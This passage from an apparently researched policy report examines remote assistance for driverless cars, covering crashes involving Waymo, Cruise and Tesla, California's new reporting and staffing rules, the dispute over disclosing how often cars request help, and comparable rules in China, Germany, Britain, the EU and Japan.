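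The rule has a drawback, because many collisions are minor and a car that waits in the lane may cause another. Koopman suggests that Cruise might have programmed its cars to clear the lane quickly because officials and residents had complained about blocked streets. The only reason the investigators published was the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition. A narrower rule would require approval only if a pedestrian or cyclist might be involved, but the software would have to recognise that possibility. In this case it had enough information to do so, because it had tracked the woman until shortly before the impact and treated the object it hit as a possible person.

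### After a crash in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a nine-year-old girl ran between stopped cars into the path of an empty Waymo car outside a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her. Waymo says the car had slowed to below 6 mph when it hit her. The girl fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and the car stopped in its lane almost immediately.

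A remote assistant in Novi contacted 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The NTSB does not blame remote assistance for this crash, and braking for the girl was the car's job. Unlike in the Cruise case, someone at the company alerted the emergency services, and a remote assistant was involved before the car pulled over.

The comparison is limited because the girl had walked away from the car, which made moving it a much easier decision than if a person had been trapped underneath. The NTSB also does not say how long the car stood in the lane or whether it would have pulled over by itself if the assistant had been slower.

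### Crashes during remote driving at Tesla

Tesla has reported to NHTSA three crashes that happened while a remote operator was moving or guiding the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes the first two, both in Austin with a safety monitor but no passengers in the car. In July 2025 the monitor asked for help, and an operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator drove into a temporary construction barricade. The car site ArenaEV gives the speeds as 8 mph and 9 mph.

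The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, after a Tesla stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help getting out. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes Tesla's report that the car went onto a grassy slope while the ADS "was being supported remotely". The car then hit a tree stump. Tesla coded this crash, unlike the other two, as remote operation. But "supported" could also describe advice, so it is unclear from the wording alone whether the operator was steering or the car was following a path the operator had suggested.

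These crashes concern a different part of the companies' safety claim than the Austin school bus incident does. A collision check should catch a fence in the car's path. Either no such check was active while the operators were driving, or it failed to prevent contact with a fence and a barricade. In its letter to Markey, Tesla did not promise that the car would stop itself from hitting something.

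The 10 mph cap that Tesla described to Markey did at least some good. The two Austin crashes happened just below that speed, and hitting a fence at 8 mph is unlikely to hurt anyone inside the car. It could still seriously injure a person standing in front of the fence.

The published descriptions do not give the link delay or say which camera views the operators had. At 8 mph, a car travels 3.6 metres during a one-second lapse, which is more than enough to mount a kerb. An operator who joins partway through an awkward situation may also miss a slope or low stump that a driver in the seat would see or feel.

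### The freeway ban of November 2026

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after the company's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or stop the traffic behind them. With the ban, safety problems halted the company's freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

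The DMV's reported finding is about the cars' behavior and does not establish that remote staff contributed. If the cars asked for help, they may have entered the construction zone before an answer arrived, which could easily happen at freeway speeds.

Assistants in the Karlsruhe experiment needed 28 seconds on average to classify an obstacle. A car at 65 mph would travel about 800 metres in that time. To get advice before reaching a lane closure, it would have to notice the problem from that far away, slow down sharply or stop on the freeway. Remote assistance is therefore much less useful for an unexpected lane closure on a freeway than for one on a city street, where a car can usually wait. On a freeway, the software has to recognise the first cones and signs by itself, or staff have to warn it about the closure in advance.

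### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

The Austin incident shows that a wrong answer from a remote assistant can lead a car to break a law it was obeying. Neither this incident nor the others show how often such failures happen, because the companies would not tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey the total number of requests for assistance.

The public record is consistent with very different error rates for Waymo's assistants on questions about school buses. If the wrong "No" on 12 January was their only such mistake during the school year, the error rate would be 0.1 per cent for 1,000 questions and 2 per cent for 50. If they also made ten similar mistakes that no investigator has described, the rates would be 1.1 and 22 per cent.

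Tesla's three remote-driving crashes are also hard to judge without knowing the number of sessions. Three crashes in 300 sessions would be a very poor record, while three in 30,000 would be much better, though what the operators hit would still matter.

Local monitoring also affects which failures get reported. Koopman points out that most of the school bus reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car. Austin's long list of violations therefore doesn't show that Waymo's cars or assistants did worse there than elsewhere.

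Koopman also roughly estimates that Waymo's record of school bus violations might be ten times worse than human drivers'. Even if this is right, the estimate covers the combined performance of the software and the assistants, so we can't use it to work out how many of the violations began with a bad answer from an assistant.

Bus cameras also record an assistant's mistake only when it leads a car to pass a bus illegally. If an assistant wrongly says that a parked bus has active signals, the car waits needlessly and holds up traffic, but the camera records no violation. There is also no incident to report when a car's software can't resolve a situation and an assistant correctly tells the car to stay put. The public cases therefore include the most visible errors and almost no successes, so they can't show whether a fleet would be safer with less remote assistance.

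Waymo's logs could supply much of the missing information. Reviewers could take every request about a possible school bus over several months, compare each answer with the recorded video and count the mistakes in both directions. They would also need to look for school buses that the cars passed without requesting assistance. Waymo is a party to the NTSB's investigation, so the agency is well placed to request these records.

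## What American regulators are told

American regulators mostly receive reports of events that can follow a request for help, such as a long stop or a crash, and hear much less about the request itself. In California, the DMV issues permits to test and deploy driverless vehicles, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid rides in them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports nationwide.

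### Why California dropped disengagement reports

For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, meaning each time a vehicle switched out of autonomous mode. The DMV dropped this requirement in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The same rules allowed heavy driverless trucks in the state, as Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reports.

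The California DMV originally planned to keep disengagement reports. After it released its proposal for comment in April 2025, companies objected that many disengagements had nothing to do with safety. According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old requirement covered precautionary and routine takeovers as well as failures. The department accepted the objection and no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of how safely the software performs.

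Disengagement rates depend partly on when a company tells its test drivers to take over. Two companies could test identical cars for 10,000 miles each and report different rates. If one tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, they might do so 20 times, or once every 500 miles. If the other tells its drivers to wait for a clear problem, they might take over four times, or once every 2,500 miles. The first company would report five times as many disengagements, although the software is the same and its testing is probably safer. The rate at which driverless cars request remote help has a similar weakness.

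Disengagement reports also showed almost nothing about remote assistance. A car stays in autonomous mode while a remote worker answers its request for help with, for example, traffic cones, so a company could have answered thousands of requests without reporting a disengagement.

### The four monthly reports

The new rules in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* require companies with testing permits to send the department up to four kinds of monthly report, depending on the permit.

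| Report | What a company must report | What it shows about remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the ADS from driving reliably | Nothing directly, though "loss of communication" is a possible cause |
| Vehicle immobilizations | A driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and somebody has to retrieve or drive it | Whether remote assistance tried to move it, and whether a remote driver did |
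| Hard braking | The ADS slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Nothing |
| Miles | Distance in autonomous mode during testing | Nothing |

These duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that some provisions applied immediately and the department is phasing in others. If the 120 days ran from adoption, the duties began on 26 August 2026, so only a few months of reports could exist by December.

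The monthly duties in Article 3.7 apply to testing, while California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers fleets past that stage. A company that applies to deploy a Level 4 vehicle must submit data on its immobilizations and hard braking from the previous 12 months, along with its federal crash reports. The department also describes monthly or quarterly data as part of its wider oversight.

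System failures are more closely related to safety than disengagements were, but companies must use more judgement to identify them. If a test driver brakes because the car has misread a temporary sign, engineers could call this a malfunction or an ordinary mistake by software that was working as designed. The definition of a system failure includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which is broad enough to cover many mistakes, but the company makes the initial decision about whether an event qualifies. The rules do close one loophole by requiring companies to report a failure even if their simulations predict that nothing bad would have happened.

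#### What counts as an immobilization

Immobilization reports are the most useful of the four for studying remote assistance. For each case, the company gives the time, the coordinates, the vehicle's identification number and how many minutes the vehicle was stopped before somebody drove it. The company must also say whether the vehicle was on rail tracks, blocking an emergency vehicle, or within 50 metres of another of its stuck vehicles.

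The rules' definition of an immobilized car leaves out many long stops. A car that blocks a lane for 25 minutes counts if a roadside worker has to drive it away, but not if it is waiting in a backlog of requests and drives on once an assistant answers. Other motorists are delayed just as long in both cases. Many of the Waymos that stalled in the San Francisco power cut would therefore not have counted. A car that stops on the shoulder doesn't count either, because it isn't in a travel lane.

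Better remote assistance can also reduce immobilizations without any improvement in the driving. If 100 cars get stuck in a month and assistants free 60 of them, the company reports 40 immobilizations. If better tools let assistants free 80 of the 100, it reports 20.

The reporting form seems to conflict with the definition of an immobilized vehicle. The form lists a remote assistant's command as one way a vehicle may have left the lane, but the definition covers only vehicles that need retrieving or that a person has to drive. A vehicle moved with Waymo's tool for creeping forward at 2 mph might or might not count. If Tesla moved a stuck car with its remote driving mode, that would clearly count. Two companies could therefore clear the same lane remotely and report different totals.

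### Why remote drivers need a permit and assistants do not

The 2025 proposal would have required a California DMV permit for every remote assistant as well as every remote driver. Companies commented that assistants do not perform the dynamic driving task or take over when the ADS fails, and the DMV agreed. It had wanted the permits mainly to check driving records, which mattered less for staff who do not drive. It also noted that assistants frequently join and leave companies, so individual permits would burden the industry.

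The adopted rules apply to deployed fleets as well as testing:

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the previous three years | Valid |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no at-fault crash with an injury or death, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Fatigue | The company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No requirement |
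| Training | Certification for each driving task | Certification for each type of request |
| Stopping the vehicle | Must be able to bring it to a controlled stop | Must be able to bring it to a controlled stop |

The department took its distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants from SAE's definitions. That is a reasonable way to decide whose driving record to check, since a clean record shows little about whether somebody can interpret a camera image in a few seconds, but it is a poor reason to treat fatigue differently. A tired assistant could easily make a mistake like the one in Austin. The remote driver of a heavy truck in California must follow the legal limits on truckers' working hours, but the rules set no such limits for an assistant for the same truck, so they would allow Aurora's 12-hour shifts for assistants.

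The licence rule does not settle the dispute over Waymo's staff in the Philippines. It requires a valid licence but does not specify the issuing country, and the company must record which jurisdiction issued it. Read literally, the rule would allow a Philippine licence.

Without the permit, the DMV will also not automatically have a list of everyone who advises cars in California. Companies must still tell it how they assign requests and how they decide how many assistants need to be on duty. When a company applies for a permit to run vehicles without a driver, it must also summarise what triggers a request, how quickly assistants respond, what data they see, and the average and maximum delay on the link. The DMV can therefore require delay figures that Senator Markey could not get from Aurora or Tesla.

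The list does not include how often vehicles ask for help. The department had also wanted to know how many people were available to retrieve stuck vehicles, where they were located, and how quickly they could respond, but it dropped this request after companies commented that these details change with operational needs. Immobilization reports will partly make up for this by recording how many minutes stuck vehicles waited.

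Outsiders may see much less than the department does. A company can black out what it considers confidential if it identifies the material and justifies the redaction. The redacted version may then be available under California's public records law. The department can also send parts of an application to outside experts, who must keep any confidential material secret.

### Paid rides, crashes and the Zoox exemption

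The CPUC's data on passenger service come closest to showing publicly how often robotaxis receive remote assistance. Hubbard's figure of 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles for Waymo in the third quarter of 2026 comes from these data. If July and August were as busy as September, that was about one stop for every 28 rides.

The frequency of Waymo's remote assistance is therefore partly public, even though the company would not give it to Markey. But the count presumably leaves out cases where a car asks for help while moving and solves the problem before it has to stop.

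NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and last amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an ADS is in use or shortly after. Tesla used the report's code for remote operation for only one of the three crashes described earlier. Advice from a remote assistant may appear only in the written description, where companies can claim confidentiality.

California has tied its own crash reporting to this order. Companies must send the state DMV the full federal report for any crash in California, and the DMV will keep applying the June 2025 requirements even if NHTSA withdraws them. The DMV can also request more information, such as sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash, but that may not be enough to explain what a remote assistant did. In the Karlsruhe experiment, classifying an obstacle took 28 seconds on average. If an exchange of that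 length ended ten seconds before impact, the car would have sent its request 38 seconds before the crash, and investigators would need the company's assistance logs. The DMV's list of examples doesn't mention these logs, although the list is open-ended.

NHTSA's exemption for Zoox differed in that it set a condition on the remote staff themselves, requiring an attentive assistant to be ready to stop each vehicle. This condition applied whether or not a car requested help, so compliance would not have shown how much help the cars needed. The exemption also covered only Zoox and has since expired.

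### Three events and the records they leave

Three examples show how remote assistance can turn out for a driverless car in California. In the first, the car stops behind a parked lorry and signals for help, an assistant approves a path after 20 seconds, and the car drives on. In the second, an assistant fails to free a car stuck in a traffic lane, and a roadside worker drives it away 25 minutes later. In the third, an assistant tells the car that an object ahead is an empty bag, but the object is solid and the car hits it.

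The table assumes that the car is subject to Article 3.7's reporting duties and carries paying passengers where the CPUC's data require it. This combination is artificial because California forbids fares during testing, but it shows what each reporting channel could capture.

| Channel | Answer in 20 seconds | Stuck car driven away | Crash after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former disengagement reports | Nothing | Probably a disengagement when the worker took over | Nothing, unless somebody took over |
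| DMV system failures | Nothing, as there is no test driver | Nothing | Nothing |
| DMV immobilizations | Nothing | A full entry, including the attempt at remote assistance | An entry only if the car then blocks a lane and cannot continue |
| DMV hard braking | Nothing, unless the car braked hard | The same | Possibly an entry, without the advice |
| CPUC data | Probably one more stop in the total | Probably one more stop in the total | One more stop, if the car stopped for the advice |
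| NHTSA crash reports, copied to the DMV | Nothing | Nothing | A report if the crash meets the order's criteria, with the advice visible only if the company mentions it |

The miles from all three trips also count in the mileage reports. The Zoox condition would have required an attentive assistant for each trip, without distinguishing between the trips.

The 20-second request is by far the most common of these events, and each one adds at most one to a quarterly total. This is probably acceptable to other road users, who lose very little time. But to work out how much a fleet depends on people, a researcher would need to know what each request was about and what the car would have done without an answer.

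Reports of stuck cars provide the clearest record of remote involvement. The company must tell the DMV when remote assistance has tried and failed to move a vehicle. It does not have to report what the assistant advised, how long the car waited for an answer, or whether the car rejected the advice. An analyst could count the failures but not tell whether bad advice, a slow reply, or a broken wheel caused them.

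The crash receives more official attention, but the assistant's part in it may be harder to see. An assistant who calls an object an empty bag is giving advice, so the code for remote operation would not clearly apply. If the company reported only that the car struck an object in its lane, a reader would naturally blame the car's perception software.

#### Wrong advice without a crash

Wrong advice that doesn't cause a crash can go unreported through all of these channels. The Austin incident became public because a camera recorded the car and NTSB investigated. California has since added another way for regulators to learn of such incidents. As of 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent.

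If an officer in California saw a car pass a school bus, as in Austin, the notice would record the alleged violation, time, place and number plate, but it would not have to include anything about remote assistance. The DMV could then formally request information, including an assistant's answer, but it would first need a reason to suspect that an assistant had given one.

### The argument over assistance frequency

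The seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that because the companies promote driverless cars as a way to remove human error, the public should know how much the cars still rely on human judgement. In its view, frequent help challenges the companies' claims about autonomy even when nobody steers the cars remotely. It particularly criticizes Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars remotely and which sells a system called "Full Self-Driving" that needs constant human supervision.

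A fleet's good crash record benefits its passengers however often the cars ask people for help. A stronger reason for disclosing how often they ask is that the frequency shows what might happen if the help stopped. Suppose one fleet actually needs an answer every 10 miles on average and another every 1,000, and both lose contact with their operations centres. If the cars travel at 12 mph and these situations arise at random, about 63 per cent of the first fleet would need help within 50 minutes, compared with about 1 per cent of the second. City officials planning for an earthquake or a power cut would want to know how often their local fleet needs help.

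The first of companies' three main replies concerns trade secrets. Waymo treats its staffing ratios as confidential, and a competitor could learn something about a company's progress and costs from a falling request rate. This objection seems fairly weak for a single rate, because it reveals no method and Waymo's stop rate in California is already public. It is more convincing for a breakdown by location and type of situation, which would show a competitor exactly where the cars have difficulty. Markey's questions had no legal force, whereas a company that redacts information in a DMV filing has to justify doing so.

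Companies also object that their figures are not comparable, and the evidence supports them. Motional's cars usually stop before requesting help, while Waymo's often keep driving, and some of their requests are about whether the cabin is clean. Requests per 1,000 miles would therefore measure different things at the two companies. A shared definition would help, but two companies could still set their software to request help at different levels of uncertainty.

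Waymo also argues that a raw count of requests is not material because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. This is a good objection to publishing only the raw count, but not to disclosure in general, since a company that knows how many requests its cars resolve alone could also publish how many they don't.

### Measures that could answer both sides

To satisfy both sides, a measure would have to show how much a fleet depends on people without revealing much of its software or rewarding companies for changing when their cars request help. The table compares some possible measures.

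| Measure | Risk to trade secrets | Comparable between companies? | Shows dependence on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | Low | No | Poorly |
| Answered requests per 1,000 miles | Low | Only if staff are equally quick | Somewhat |
| Share of sessions in which a person changed the outcome | Low for one overall figure | Fairly, with a shared method of review | Well |
| Minutes spent blocking traffic while waiting for help | Low | Fairly, on similar streets | Partly |
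| Crashes soon after remote input | Low | Fairly, with enough crashes | Poorly, but shows a possible harm |

Counting only answered requests can make a company's software look better because its staff are slow, even though this method seems to meet Waymo's objection. Suppose two companies have identical cars that each send 100 requests per company over a given distance, and half of the requests still open resolve themselves every ten seconds. A company whose assistants answer after three seconds will answer 81 requests, while one whose assistants take 20 seconds will answer 25. The second company will appear to need less than a third as much help, although its riders wait longer.

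The share of sessions in which a person changed the outcome comes closest to what Markey wants to know. Waymo told the CPUC that measuring this would require expert review of every stop. At five minutes each, reviewing the third quarter's 161,824 stops would take about 13,500 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 stops would take about 83 hours and give the share to within about 3 percentage points, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

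Reviewers would still have to estimate what the car would have done without an answer, and outsiders would have to trust the reviewers' judgement or check some of the recordings. A random sample would also be too small to find rare, dangerous mistakes. If assistants gave one dangerous answer in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Finding such mistakes would take separate samples of questions about school buses, pedestrians and other subjects where a wrong answer could kill someone.

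Time spent blocking traffic is easier to verify than the number of requests for help, because people on the street can see it. The two measures can also rank fleets in opposite orders. Over 1,000 miles, a fleet that stops five times for ten seconds each blocks traffic for 50 seconds, while one that stops once for five minutes blocks it for 300. The first requests help five times as often, but other drivers would probably prefer it. However, a company could reduce this time by making its cars drive on when they are unsure, so the figure would mean little without crash and violation data.

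Companies could report with a simple yes or no whether a remote assistant gave input before each crash, which would reveal almost nothing about their software. Cars request help in difficult scenes, so crashes might be more common after advice even if the advice prevented many others. Regulators could use these answers to find crashes worth investigating, but the answers would not be enough to show that an assistant was at fault.

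None of these measures alone would satisfy both sides. Together, the sampled share of sessions and the time spent blocking traffic would answer most of each side's objections, because the first shows how much people contribute and the second shows how the public is affected. Companies with small fleets would have a better case for keeping detailed figures private, because with only a few hundred sessions a month, one difficult building site could sharply change even the overall rate.

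### New rules and pending bills in late 2026

Since July 2026, California has required companies applying for permits for light driverless vehicles to certify that staff who can see a vehicle's situation will answer a phone line for emergency workers within 30 seconds. The companies must also be able to direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. In another power cut, one such message could keep many cars away from junctions where the traffic lights are out and spare remote assistants many requests, though it would help less with cars already stuck there.

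If a heavy truck has no driver on board and police or road workers set up a detour, the rules require a remote assistant or remote driver to follow their directions. Staff may not choose the alternative route using only an ordinary mapping app, because such apps do not show where a large truck may legally go.

The DMV's November ban on Waymo's freeway driving matches a power in California's deployment rules, which let the department immediately restrict the types of road a company uses if it finds an imminent hazard. The DMV lifts the restriction once the company has shown how it corrected the problem. Waymo's submission could show whether the cars that entered construction zones had requested remote assistance, but the public would learn this only if the DMV or Waymo released that part.

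Markey's office had found no federal standards for remote assistance when it published its report, and Markey has promised a bill. His office calls for clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further, and argues that a vehicle with nobody on board needs stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver. The report does not propose a maximum delay, a minimum number of assistants or a definition of assistance frequency. A bill that required companies to publish the frequency would need that definition. A broader bill on autonomous vehicles has also been before Congress, and American transport unions oppose it on safety grounds, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

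## Rules on remote supervision in China, Europe and Japan

China's transport ministry sets a minimum number of remote staff for driverless taxis. German law defines the remote person's title and duties and requires a minimum level of education. Britain and Japan hold a licensed operator responsible and let that operator decide how many remote staff to use.

### China's minimum of one person for three taxis

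The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a safety officer on board almost every automated bus, taxi and lorry. The main exception is a "fully autonomous" taxi, which may run without one if the city government approves, the taxi stays in a designated area, and the company has at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles.

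Safety officers must know traffic law and the routes and be able to take control of the vehicle in an emergency. The company must retrain them promptly whenever the driving software changes. This is sensible because an update can change which situations trigger a request for help and how the car uses the response.

The guidelines were still labelled a trial when Georgetown University's CSET translated them in October 2025. On 30 November 2026, the state news agency article *中国经济看“新”丨从“能跑”到“好用”，无人驾驶加速驶向现实生活* (叶 and 王, 2026) cited the ratio as a current requirement and calculated that every 1,000 driverless taxis need more than 300 remote posts. If the ratio applies to people on duty around the clock, and each works 40 hours a week, 1,000 taxis need about 1,400 employees.

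The article presents these posts partly as an answer to worries about taxi drivers' jobs. In October 2026 the State Council's general office had told officials to limit AI's impact on workers in labour-intensive industries. The ratio also creates jobs, so it could stay in place after it is no longer needed for safety.

The guidelines require the vehicle to keep at least 90 seconds of data from before an accident or a failure of the driving system, including any remote control commands the vehicle received. Ninety seconds is three times the period in California's list of examples, but a log of commands might still contain an assistant's "No" without the question it answered.

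Vehicles must also send "key" operating data in real time to the company and to local authorities. The guidelines do not specify whether remote commands count as key data. Each province reports to the ministry once a year, but the guidelines do not require anyone to publish the results.

Industry associations have added more detailed standards for this work. *智能网联汽车运行安全保障人员能力要求与培训考核规范* (2025), from 中国道路交通安全协会, covers the competence and training of safety staff. *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范 编制说明* (2025), from 交通运输部科学研究院, explains a planned standard on how remote safety officers should work. Under Chinese law, association standards are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator adopts them.

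China's mandatory national safety standard for autonomous driving systems will take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the standard covers both robotaxis and cars with a human backup, and that manufacturers must match the safety of human drivers. The standard should make vehicle rules more uniform. *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley, described Chinese regulation as fragmented.

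### Why Chinese companies report far higher ratios

WeRide (2026), a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in March that its ratio had improved from one remote assistant for 10 vehicles in 2024 to one for 40. In May, WeRide (2026) gave the same figure for its "remote safety officers" and put its Chinese fleet at about 1,000 cars. That fleet needs 25 people on duty at WeRide's ratio and would need 333 at the ministry's.

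The guidelines' definitions may explain the gap. Their categories come from a national standard in which "highly autonomous" means Level 4 and "fully autonomous" means Level 5, where the vehicle can drive anywhere. Chinese companies describe their robotaxis as Level 4. Read literally, the guidelines would require a safety officer inside each of these cars, and the one-to-three ratio would apply only to Level 5 taxis, which nobody operates. The guidelines also cover only vehicles with national product approval, while many robotaxis have operated under separate rules for testing and demonstration. Cities may therefore have allowed other ratios under their own permits.

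AutocarMax's *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业* (2026), a self-published car column, still calls the staffing ratio the main bottleneck for robotaxis. It says safety staff account for 38 per cent of the cost of an average order at Baidu's Apollo Go, which gave more than 250,000 rides in a week in October 2026. The column gives no source for that share and no staffing ratio for the company.

The column also reproduces a broker's estimates, which are easier to test. Staff account for 230 yuan of the 575 yuan daily cost of Apollo Go's fifth-generation car. For the sixth generation, they account for 77 yuan of 294, and the car loses 6 yuan a day. Since 77 is a third of 230, the broker may have assumed one safety officer for every three cars instead of one per car. At WeRide's ratio, the same wages would come to about 6 yuan per car, turning the daily loss into a profit of about 65 yuan. A company with those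 costs would have a strong reason to seek a looser rule.

Pony.ai, another large operator, gave no remote assistance ratio in its *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), although Longport quotes its executive Wang Haojun calling the ratio one of the keys to running a large fleet. Technology chief Tiancheng Lou said on the call that assistants give only high-level guidance and do not control the car, and concluded that wrong input from them cannot cause an accident. That conclusion is too strong, because the wrong answer in Austin sent a car past a school bus without anybody steering it.

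*深圳Ai無人計程車2026* (張, 2026) cites unnamed insiders who said that one remote worker in Shenzhen could monitor 15 cars at once. This is weak evidence, and "monitor" is ambiguous. Fifteen is a modest number if the workers wait for requests, as Waymo's do, but they probably miss a lot if they actively watch all 15 cars. That is more than twice the number that people monitored best in the Coventry experiment.

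WeRide's ratios also vary by location. The company said in May that it had not reached one to 40 abroad, and its medium-term aim in Abu Dhabi was one to 10, its old ratio in China.

Chinese authorities can also stop approving additional driverless cars, a less targeted measure than a staffing rule. They did this after about a hundred Baidu robotaxis caused chaos in Wuhan in 2026, although WeRide's existing fleet kept running. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, reports that approvals had resumed by late July.

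### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its road traffic act in 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles in operating areas that the authorities approve. The vehicle's registered keeper must provide "technical supervision" by a natural person, who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres. This person is not the driver and does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle must be able to drive without such monitoring.

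The act describes in some detail what happens when the vehicle can't continue. Suppose a lorry blocks the lane, and the car can pass only by crossing a solid white line:

1. The car puts itself into a minimal risk condition, in the safest place it can reach and with its hazard lights on.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough and it would not endanger traffic.
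4. The car carries out the manoeuvre itself, but must refuse if it would endanger people.

The car in this example may be able to drive around the lorry, but it has to ask first because the act does not let it decide by itself to break a traffic rule. Better software would not remove this legal limit. The number of such requests would also depend partly on how often people park badly.

If the car stops for another reason, such as a scene it can't interpret, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre for the car to carry out instead of approving one it proposes. If the radio link fails or the supervisor switches the system off, the car must reach a minimal risk condition without help.

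The act fits yes-or-no approvals and suggested paths better than factual questions. A German supervisor decides whether a manoeuvre is safe, so a request about a stopped bus would presumably be for permission to pass it. A supervisor making that decision may look for children as well as flashing lights. But the vehicle's duty to refuse, like the collision checks described earlier, works only if the software recognises the danger.

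An ordinance of 2022 generally requires supervisors to have a degree in engineering or a state technician's certificate in a related field, as well as training on the vehicle and a driving licence. No American company told Senator Markey that it required anything similar. An engineer may be better at diagnosing a faulty sensor, but is probably no better at reading a police officer's gestures. The rule probably makes supervisors more expensive without improving the answers to most requests.

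Germany's rules on records are more useful. The keeper must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, and the list includes:

- the number and times of approved manoeuvres
- commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside
- the delay and bandwidth of the connection
- the vehicle's position and speed

The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand these data and share them with researchers in anonymised form. It could therefore calculate how often supervisors approve manoeuvres in each fleet, a measure similar to the one that all seven American companies withheld from Markey. The calculation would exclude requests that a car resolved before anybody answered.

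Remote driving falls under a separate German ordinance, which took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for a car with no "user-in-charge", its term for a person inside who could take over. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. A licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. If a car misjudges a junction, the regulator would probably hold the authorised entity responsible, but if the car then blocks the junction for half an hour because nobody answers its request for help, the regulator would probably turn to the operator.

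Responsibility is less clearly divided between the operator and the authorised entity when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer and the car acts on it. The operator employed the assistant, but the authorised entity designed the car to rely on the answer. Regulators can penalise either or both.

The act also defines a vehicle as not travelling "autonomously" if anyone is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A remote safety officer who watches three taxis, ready to take control, is a safeguard under China's guidelines but might stop the taxis from counting as autonomous in Britain. An officer who only waited for requests would not disqualify them.

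The act lets the government require companies to collect and share data, but leaves the details of remote-intervention records to regulations and licence conditions. The data go to the government and, after an incident, to inspectors whose job is to find causes, not to assign blame. Withholding safety information can be a crime. The government must also publish a yearly report on how automated vehicles perform, though the act does not require the report to count remote interventions.

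In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027, with small driverless passenger pilots from spring 2026. Nobody has therefore tested the act's operator licensing scheme on a large fleet yet.

### The European Union and the United Nations

The European Union regulates the vehicle and leaves most rules on its operation to member states. A 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems defines a "remote intervention operator", who may help from outside the vehicle but must not drive it. Vehicles must record their requests to this operator and the input they receive. Manufacturers report safety-critical events to the authorities that approved the vehicle. The regulation does not set a staffing ratio or decide who is liable under national law when a remote operator makes a mistake.

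These records should be better than a crash report for investigating a case like the one in Austin, because they contain both sides of the exchange. But they are recorded in the vehicle, and a regulator may not routinely read them.

United Nations rules also regulate remote operations centres only indirectly. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 lets an automated system satisfy that requirement if it complies with national law. The Straits Times mentions the adoption of a global UN regulation on automated driving. UN vehicle regulations set requirements for vehicles and manufacturers, so permits, staffing and liability for remote staff remain national matters.

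### Japan

Japan planned for remote supervision before it allowed Level 4 services. The transport ministry (MLIT) wrote *限定地域での無人自動運転移動サービスにおいて旅客自動車運送事業者が安全性・利便性を確保するためのガイドライン* for services it hoped to see in 2020. The ministry asked companies to make a driverless vehicle as safe and convenient as one with a driver. The remote monitor was apparently to accept a driver's legal duties. Companies also had to keep records of accidents and trips.

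An amended Road Traffic Act replaced part of that approach in April 2023. A company now needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police. The company must appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely by video and sound. If the monitoring equipment fails, the service must stop. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send somebody to the scene.

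This makes the remote person more responsible for what happens around the drive than for the driving itself. In the Cruise case, that duty would have mattered most in the first minutes after the car stopped.

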